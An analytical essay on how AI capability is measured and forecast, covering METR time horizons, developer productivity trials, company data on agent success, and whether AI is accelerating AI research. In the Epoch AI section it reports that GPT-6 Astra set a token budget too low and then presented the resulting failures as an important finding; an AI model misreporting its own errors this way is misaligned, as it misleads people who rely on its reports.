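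The models were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR also thought better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. In Snorkel AI's figures for autumn 2026, an AI judge of code quality rejected more than a third of the working solutions by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the gap has not closed.

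### Do developers work faster?

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so the result surprised METR and many other experts.

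That trial describes tools that are now more than a year and a half old. METR (2026) reported in February on a second one, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 developers from the original trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
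| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so the data alone don't prove that AI saved time. METR believes the true savings were larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

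A few such tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. A trial that includes all ten would find that AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the trial would find no saving.

METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more developers. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, so the time they recorded for a task became unreliable. METR called its new data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up had grown. In its progress report for the same months, METR was more confident and described the recent models' effect as "material acceleration".

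One solution is to give everyone AI and the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (extra training for an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

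The pilot avoids the main faults of the earlier trial because participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back tasks. But it compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves over working without AI. The ratio also depends on how quickly the work runs into diminishing returns. For example, Opus 4.6 users might make the script 3 times as fast after 4.4 hours and only 3.2 times as fast after eight. If Fable 5 users reached 3.2 times in 4.4 hours, they would be 1.8 times as quick, but their script would be only 7% faster than the Opus 4.6 users' script at 4.4 hours.

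Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, which is roughly how long METR's horizon takes to double. A speed-up of 1.8 times is close to a doubling, but this is only one task, and a computer can measure its result. There is no general reason why doubling the horizon should double a person's speed.

### How often do delegated jobs succeed?

OpenAI's researchers give agents a large share of their daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished this work without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

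Log-odds make it possible to compare these gains with those on benchmarks:

| Work | Gain in log-odds per month |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's jobs of two to four hours | 0.15 |
| OpenAI's jobs of four to eight hours | 0.18 |
| METR's curve at 3.6 to 4 months per doubling | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Pro, best reported scores | 0.32 |

By this measure, agents improved about as fast at OpenAI's own work as on METR's tasks, and about half as fast as on SWE-bench Pro. This is the best evidence so far that practical ability has kept pace with METR's time horizon.

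But the jobs in October were not the same as those in March. OpenAI put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If these were the only two kinds of work and monitoring grew from a tenth of all jobs to half, overall success would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will ask for more of that work.

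The mix can also shift the other way, because people try harder jobs when agents succeed at the easy ones. OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes agents handling increasingly complex tasks. Grouping jobs by how long they take a human removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour jobs can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could settle the question by giving October's jobs to the agents it had in March.

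The September report also announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour jobs, because an agent that can do some very long tasks may still fail at most of them.

Usage figures are less informative than success rates because an agent that runs all day and fails adds as much to them as one that succeeds. By October, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per OpenAI researcher every day, 11 times as much as before, but researchers interviewed by OpenAI still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

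AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A change counts toward the 88% even if the person only corrected the agent's course once, so the figure is not a failure rate. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which covers only the jobs that researchers chose to delegate.

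Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI can write most of the code without speeding up a project much. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time, doing it instantly shortens the project by only 30%, and reviewing the extra code may use up some of the time saved.

Anthropic uses another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. By Anthropic's own estimate, which The Rundown AI reported, this share grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude provided some of the ratings behind the estimate. The increase reflects how people choose to work as well as what the model can do.

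The time an agent spends working can't stand in for its time horizon. In a passage reproduced by the website Ftrain, Anthropic contrasted METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the length of turns in Claude Code, where only one in a thousand lasted more than 42 minutes. It warned that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The five hours refer to how long tasks take a human, and they come from an idealized test in which nobody interacts with the model, whereas in everyday use Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

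### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some whole projects in 2026 went far faster than these success rates would suggest. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, so the work averaged almost 49,000 lines a day.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by Engineer's Codex. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

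Porting a program means rewriting it in another language without changing what it does. AI is unusually well suited to this work if the program already has good tests. Nobody has to decide what the new version should do, because an agent can run the old one to find out. Tests that give the program an input and check its output work on both versions, so the agent can find most of its mistakes within minutes and fix them before building on them.

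The work also divides easily, because many agents can translate different files at the same time, each with its own checks, and a person can step in where one gets stuck. In this respect, a port of half a million lines is closer to METR's example of a thousand one-hour maths problems than to a single task lasting years. Adding up the time a person would need for each file would therefore not give a time horizon, especially since the horizon measures work done without help and both projects had an engineer in charge.

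Passing the old tests doesn't prove the new program is equally good. Users may rely on behavior that no test covers, and the new code may be harder to maintain. The estimate of a year or two is also a guess about work that nobody did, and METR has found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up are unreliable. People are also more likely to write about a port that succeeded than one they abandoned. Still, both projects produced a large amount of software with very little human labor, which few benchmarks from 2025 would have led anyone to expect.

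### Work without an answer key

When there is no old program to compare with, someone has to judge the result. METR's November 2026 update included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. None was useful to METR, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

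The designs are getting better, though. METR rated the best models' designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". METR's bar for an acceptable design is presumably lower than its standard for one it would use. The ratings have no unit, so we can't calculate a doubling time from them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

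Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Graders scored the results against a rubric of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with an average of 65%. A model would need to score 100% on a task before Epoch AI could hand that task over.

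A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that matter most. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Anyone who relied on the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, however well the rest was written.

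Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. The models generally did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong later tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for employees.

That result comes partly from how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. Epoch AI had dropped basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI fails. An all-or-nothing standard also hides improvement, since a model that went from 65% to 95% would still not meet it.

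The pace of progress may also depend on what companies train their models for. Epoch AI found a speed-up in programming and mathematics but not in its fourth measure, which uses the WeirdML problems. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for as much. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so it could have missed a change.

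### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam used the new company data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% time horizons on METR's scale. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as the same models' 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those for work inside Google. For the best model available on September 1, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the OpenAI horizon and 177 times the Google one.

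Naam attributes the gap between benchmark gains and real work to the fact that benchmarks need tasks a computer can score, which favors clear-cut problems over messy ordinary work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, and concluded that the gap is widening.

Dividing 26.7 hours by the two larger ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios were calculated from the same internal horizons, the corresponding benchmark horizons are a little over six hours.

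OpenAI's own success rates support the internal figure. Fitting METR's curve to the two groups of jobs, and treating each group as if all its jobs had the length in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on jobs of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on jobs of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
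| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The figure of 26.7 hours is much harder to believe. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which it added to its chart in February, was about 70 minutes. Reaching 26.7 hours by September 1 would take 4.5 doublings, or one every six weeks. At METR's November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have grown to about four hours, and the ratios would be 20 and 26 instead of 133 and 177. The conversion is probably at fault, because METR did not measure these horizons and the relationship between the Epoch index and METR's scale may have changed. In the essay, Naam responds to the objection that the index is not the ideal measure.

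The ratios of 33 and 41 are more plausible, but they compare different people's hours. METR's human times come from contractors who have never seen the code, while OpenAI's jobs belong to researchers who work with their own code every day. On a handful of problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for someone who knows the project, this difference alone could reduce the ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. ErnestScribbler found that even among METR's contractors, an error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

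Naam also addresses the objection that some real jobs are impossible, because researchers try ideas that don't work and some requests leave out something essential. Suppose 15% of jobs are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all jobs, an agent then has to complete 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to one instead of four to one. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, that divides the 80% horizon by 5.5 but shortens the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of jobs were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its set, so impossible jobs would lower the internal horizon much more than the benchmark one.

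Measuring in minutes also exaggerates the gap at the low end of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. If OpenAI's jobs behave similarly, an agent with a 12-minute horizon needs only slightly more ability to reach 30 minutes, and most of the improvement it needs is in the 13-fold increase from 30 minutes to six and a half hours.

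These corrections overlap, so multiplying them all together would overstate their combined effect. But unfamiliar contractors and impossible jobs could together account for most of the 33-fold gap, even if agents were just as good at OpenAI's work as at METR's. Naam's warning would still hold. If a manager sees an 80% horizon of six hours on a benchmark and delegates jobs that take the company's own staff six hours, far more than a fifth of those jobs will fail.

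The claim that the gap is widening also depends on the success rate used. In the table, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose by 30% in seven months, while METR's trend would have almost quadrupled it. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and just outside its interval of 2.1 to 4.9. Agents improved more on longer jobs than on shorter ones, which flattens the fitted curve and holds down the 80% horizon. So the gap probably did widen, but much less at 50% than at 80%, and a change in the mix of jobs could have produced either result.

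METR's comparison of cheap and costly tasks suggests another way to read the gap. Agents do worse on the costlier tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues found that they improve at a similar rate on both. If work inside companies is like the costlier tasks, practical ability is following the same trend, and a 33-fold gap puts it five doublings, or about 18 months, behind. OpenAI's 50% horizon fits this reading fairly well, but its 80% horizon does not. The comparison also covers only tasks that a program can check, so it provides no evidence about research judgment.

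Naam also addressed the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Outsiders can't test this. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam called the redactions irresponsible and urged Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has released.

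## Forecasting from the trend

To forecast a time horizon, count the doublings between today's horizon and the target, then multiply by the doubling time:

months to target = T × log₂(target/today)

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues projected that their trend reaches a 50% horizon of 200 hours, or five working weeks, in July 2027. Mid-November to mid-July is eight months, or about 2.2 doublings of 3.6 months each. Dividing 200 hours by 2^2.2 puts the trend at about 43 hours in mid-November, which agrees with reports that the newest models can complete tasks of about a working week.

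The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months. Starting from the same 43 hours, these are the dates at both ends and in the middle:

| Target horizon | Doublings | At 2.1 months | At 3.6 months | At 4.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two working weeks) | 0.9 | January 2027 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 200 hours (five working weeks) | 2.2 | April 2027 | July 2027 | October 2027 |
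| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 5.5 | November 2027 | July 2028 | February 2029 |

The fastest and slowest dates are six months apart for 200 hours and 15 months apart for 2,000 hours, because an error in the doubling time is added again with each doubling. An error in today's horizon shifts every date by the same amount. Errors in METR's human times could shift the dates by four months in either direction, which alone gives a range of March to November 2027 for 200 hours.

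All these dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon stays 2.45 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, it will reach 200 hours about nine months later, in spring 2028.

Such a forecast may be impossible to check. Measuring a 200-hour horizon requires tasks of several hundred hours that models usually fail. In March, Cotra doubted that METR could make long enough tasks to keep up even until the end of 2026. Cotra also wondered whether the time horizon still means much at this length. Several people can't share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the last, but they can divide up a month-long project. If most long projects are made up of tasks that take a few weeks each, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents planning the work and others doing it.

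Cotra thought splitting long projects into shorter tasks probably wouldn't fully work. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without understanding the whole project might itself be a two-month task. But if splitting works even partly, going from 200-hour to 2,000-hour tasks would take less new ability than a tenfold increase suggests, and the trend could steepen for that reason alone.

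### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of future AI development published in April 2025, forecast that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by the end of August that year. According to tdko, the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and about 75% in August. In log-odds, that is a gain of 0.52 compared with the forecast 1.16, so progress was less than half as fast as forecast. The first score above 85% on SWE-bench Verified came in April 2026, about eight months late.

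The scenario's forecast for task length was also too high. One version, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Two months later, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the same kind of mistake and reviewed it in August 2025. Greenblatt had considered it plausible that much larger training runs would raise 50% time horizons to eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt then forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years, which would bring it to two working weeks around the start of 2028.

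That forecast now looks too low. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 16 hours by mid-November 2026, or 24 hours if we start from its longer horizon on METR's enlarged task set. METR's trend line was at about 43 hours by then, and it reaches two working weeks in February 2027, ten months before Greenblatt's date.

Cotra's forecast of January 14, 2026, was also too low. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and at the long-run pace of slightly less than two doublings a year, the best horizon would be a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings that Cotra expected for the whole year had already happened. In March,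 Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

METR's trend line reaches about 57 hours at the end of December. The likely result is therefore more than double the January median and above that forecast's 80th percentile. The March guess was probably somewhat too high, but it could still turn out right, because the best model may be above the trend line and METR's new tasks differ from the ones Cotra had in mind.

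The forecasts from early 2025 expected too much, and those from August 2025 and January 2026 expected too little. Both of the later forecasters gave weight to the long-run average when growth had recently been faster. Here is what plain extrapolation to mid-November 2026 would have given, using horizons from METR's enlarged task set:

| Starting point | At the long-run rate | At the more recent rate |
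|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 3.6 hours (August 2025) | 17 hours (210 days per doubling) | 40 hours (135 days) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours (November 2025) | 19 hours (196 days) | 36 hours (131 days) |

The more recent rate came much closer to 43 hours in both cases. But they cover much of the same period, and growth happened to stay fast throughout it. If growth had slowed in early 2026, the recent rate would have given the worse forecast. Past accuracy is therefore not enough to choose the next rate, and a forecaster also has to consider what has been driving the growth.

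### Compute, reinforcement learning and AI's own help

A model's ability depends partly on how much computing power goes into its training and partly on how well the developer uses that power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the combined effect as effective compute, which is training compute times the "compute multipliers". These are improvements in method that get more ability out of the same hardware.

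Compute costs money, so its growth depends on what investors and customers will pay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Growth in the total can speed up even if neither company's growth does, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. This effect ends when Anthropic makes up most of the total, and growth then depends on whether Anthropic can keep up its pace. Greenblatt expected growth in compute to start slowing around 2029.

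Reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answers, probably explains much of the faster growth since 2024. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

This boost may well be temporary, because the share of training compute that a company spends on reinforcement learning can't exceed 100%. Suppose a company starts at 2% and increases its compute for reinforcement learning 20-fold a year while its total training compute grows fourfold. The share rises to 10% after one year and 50% after two. It can then at most double before compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total. The extra growth should therefore fade within a few years of the start.

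Greenblatt added that reinforcement learning may bring diminishing returns when developers keep applying it to the same underlying model. By November 2026, dprkay (2026) suspected in *dprkay's Shortform* that reinforcement learning's share of training compute was already too high to double again.

If that is right, growth should already be slowing, but METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months shows no slowdown. The argument may still be correct about reinforcement learning. Developers may have found more efficient training methods or applied reinforcement learning to better models, or something else may have started driving growth as reinforcement learning contributed less.

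The most likely candidate is AI's own contribution to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. More code also doesn't necessarily produce better models. The more direct test is whether the models have been improving faster.

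### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to answer that question from inside Anthropic. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use and benchmarks, including unreleased models' scores.

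METR concluded in its November 5 report that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

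That interval covers only one method of calculation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure could arise because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

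METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025.

Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, according to Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the full version. Readers can examine the index scores, but they have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure.

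METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. A report of fast progress could attract investors, but it also drew attention to the company's own safety limits. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

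### What a doubled pace would imply

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from compute and from better methods, and only the second is speeding up. If each used to supply half of the growth, better methods now have to supply three times as much as before to double the total. If they used to supply two thirds, the factor is 2.5.
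2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it with the same compute takes nine times the labor. For a factor of two, it takes four times the labor.
3. The easiest improvements get used up sooner when research goes faster, so the labor needed rises over time. Cotra therefore settled on a rough figure of ten.

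Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But people's estimates of their own speed-up have been unreliable before, and each step of the calculation magnifies errors from the previous step. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and better methods used to supply half of it, they now have to supply 1.8 times as much, which takes 3.2 times the labor. METR's published range is therefore consistent with anything from AI being a useful assistant to AI completely changing how research is done.

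This matters for forecasting because better models could speed up research, which would produce better models sooner and keep shortening the doubling time. The 3.6-month trend would then give dates that are too late. Cotra found that a naive extrapolation of this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year. But AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace, so if it stopped increasing, progress would gradually slow.

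The *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts because of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributed 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to AI, and so calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. If METR is right, the team had therefore underestimated the speed-up by August 2026, after overestimating progress on SWE-bench in 2025. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was also too low, at 1.15 to 1.3 times according to Mowshowitz.

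Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 a company would choose AI over the best human researchers working without AI. Their methods give dates up to about 16 months apart, even though they all depend on data from the same company. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating Anthropic employees' own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. Some of the simpler methods leave out the feedback from AI to AI research, which the main model includes. The group published quickly and warned that its calculations might contain errors.

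### A faster slope or a single jump

METR fitted two straight lines to the AECI scores, a flatter one before October 2025 and a steeper one from then on. The same scores could also show a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of improvement. Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading of the public models alone, with the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

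dprkay puts METR's recent line at 29 points a year, so the earlier line must have risen by about 15 points a year. If the change was a one-off jump of 14 points, the index would return to its old pace and gain about 15 points in the following year, but if the slope has changed, it would gain 29.

dprkay tried several lines in between. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points quite well. When the faster growth started ten weeks later, to allow for the time researchers need to put a new model to use, the slope was 1.69 times as steep. dprkay's own best guess was that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace. The error bars are also wide enough that dprkay could not rule out noise.

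The trend for Opus models alone is even steeper, at almost 35 points a year. That can't continue for long, because Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, which are improving by 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up partly by learning from Mythos. The trend for one family of models can therefore be steeper than the trend for the best models available.

METR's direct estimate, that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, is a better basis for forecasting task length than a doubling time converted from the AECI slope. Epoch AI once found that 5 points on its own index went with about one doubling of the horizon. If AECI points corresponded to the same growth, Anthropic's index, which rises 29 points a year, would imply 5.8 doublings a year, or about one every two months. That is just outside the fast end of METR's interval, probably because a point corresponds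 to less horizon growth than it used to, or because Anthropic's index has risen faster than the horizon.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's account of the report. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to using more compute and investing more.

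A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both could be true if the effect had only just become noticeable, or if AI was helping with many parts of the work without yet speeding it up overall. But the remark included no measurement, so it is weaker evidence than the steady index. The index is also limited, because Google DeepMind reported on itself and no outside group spent eleven weeks with its data.

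The reports from the two companies don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic may have benefited earlier or more from its own models, and a mix of companies that sped up and companies that didn't would produce about the 1.4 times that METR gives as its lower estimate for all developers. METR's findings at Anthropic are good evidence that AI can speed up AI development, but there is also good evidence, from the Google DeepMind report, that this hadn't happened everywhere by October.

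For the next year, 3.6 months per doubling is a reasonable central assumption, but it will take time to find out whether it holds. At that rate, the trend line would rise from 43 hours in mid-November to about 137 hours by mid-May 2027. It would reach only 78 hours if growth fell back to a doubling every seven months, and more than 300 at the fast end of METR's interval for the growth rate. After six months, the current rate and the slower one differ by a factor of less than two, while METR's interval for a single model's result has typically spanned a factor of four or more. One new result in spring 2027 will therefore not show that growth has slowed, though results from several models measured on the same tasks might.

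### Writing a claim that is still useful a year later

Past forecasts are easier to score when they name a test, a date and a success rate. The same details help with claims about what AI can do now, because they let a later reader judge how far the claim is out of date. A capability claim should include seven things:

| What to state | How much it can matter |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came out two and a half months apart, with horizons of 5.3 and 12 hours |
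| Date | At 3.6 months per doubling, the frontier horizon grows tenfold in a year |
| Test version | GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the enlarged set |
| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% on SWE-bench Pro with a plain command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's scaffold |
| Budget | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tied on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but one run cost $3,300 and the other $600 |
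| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80% |
| Interval | The 95% interval for those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours |

The test version is easy to cite because METR labels its original measurements Time Horizon 1.0 and those on the enlarged set 1.1. Writers leave out the scaffold more often than the version. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from better scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and objects that METR doesn't test models in either. If so, METR's horizons for 2025 may understate what programmers could do with the same models at work. Readers can allow for this only if the claim names the scaffold.

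Take the vague claim "AI can now do a day and a half of programming on its own." A usable version would be:

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. This means the model would be expected to complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people new to the code 12 hours. METR ran the model in its own scaffold, with a token limit high enough not to cut runs short. The estimate includes METR's March 3, 2026 correction.

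The longer version shows that the model would fail about half of the 12-hour tasks, that the true horizon could be less than half as long, and that the result applies to tasks a program can grade. A reader in February 2027 can also work out that there has been time for 3.3 doublings since the result. It will still describe Claude Opus 4.6 accurately, but the best models by then will probably have a horizon about ten times as long.
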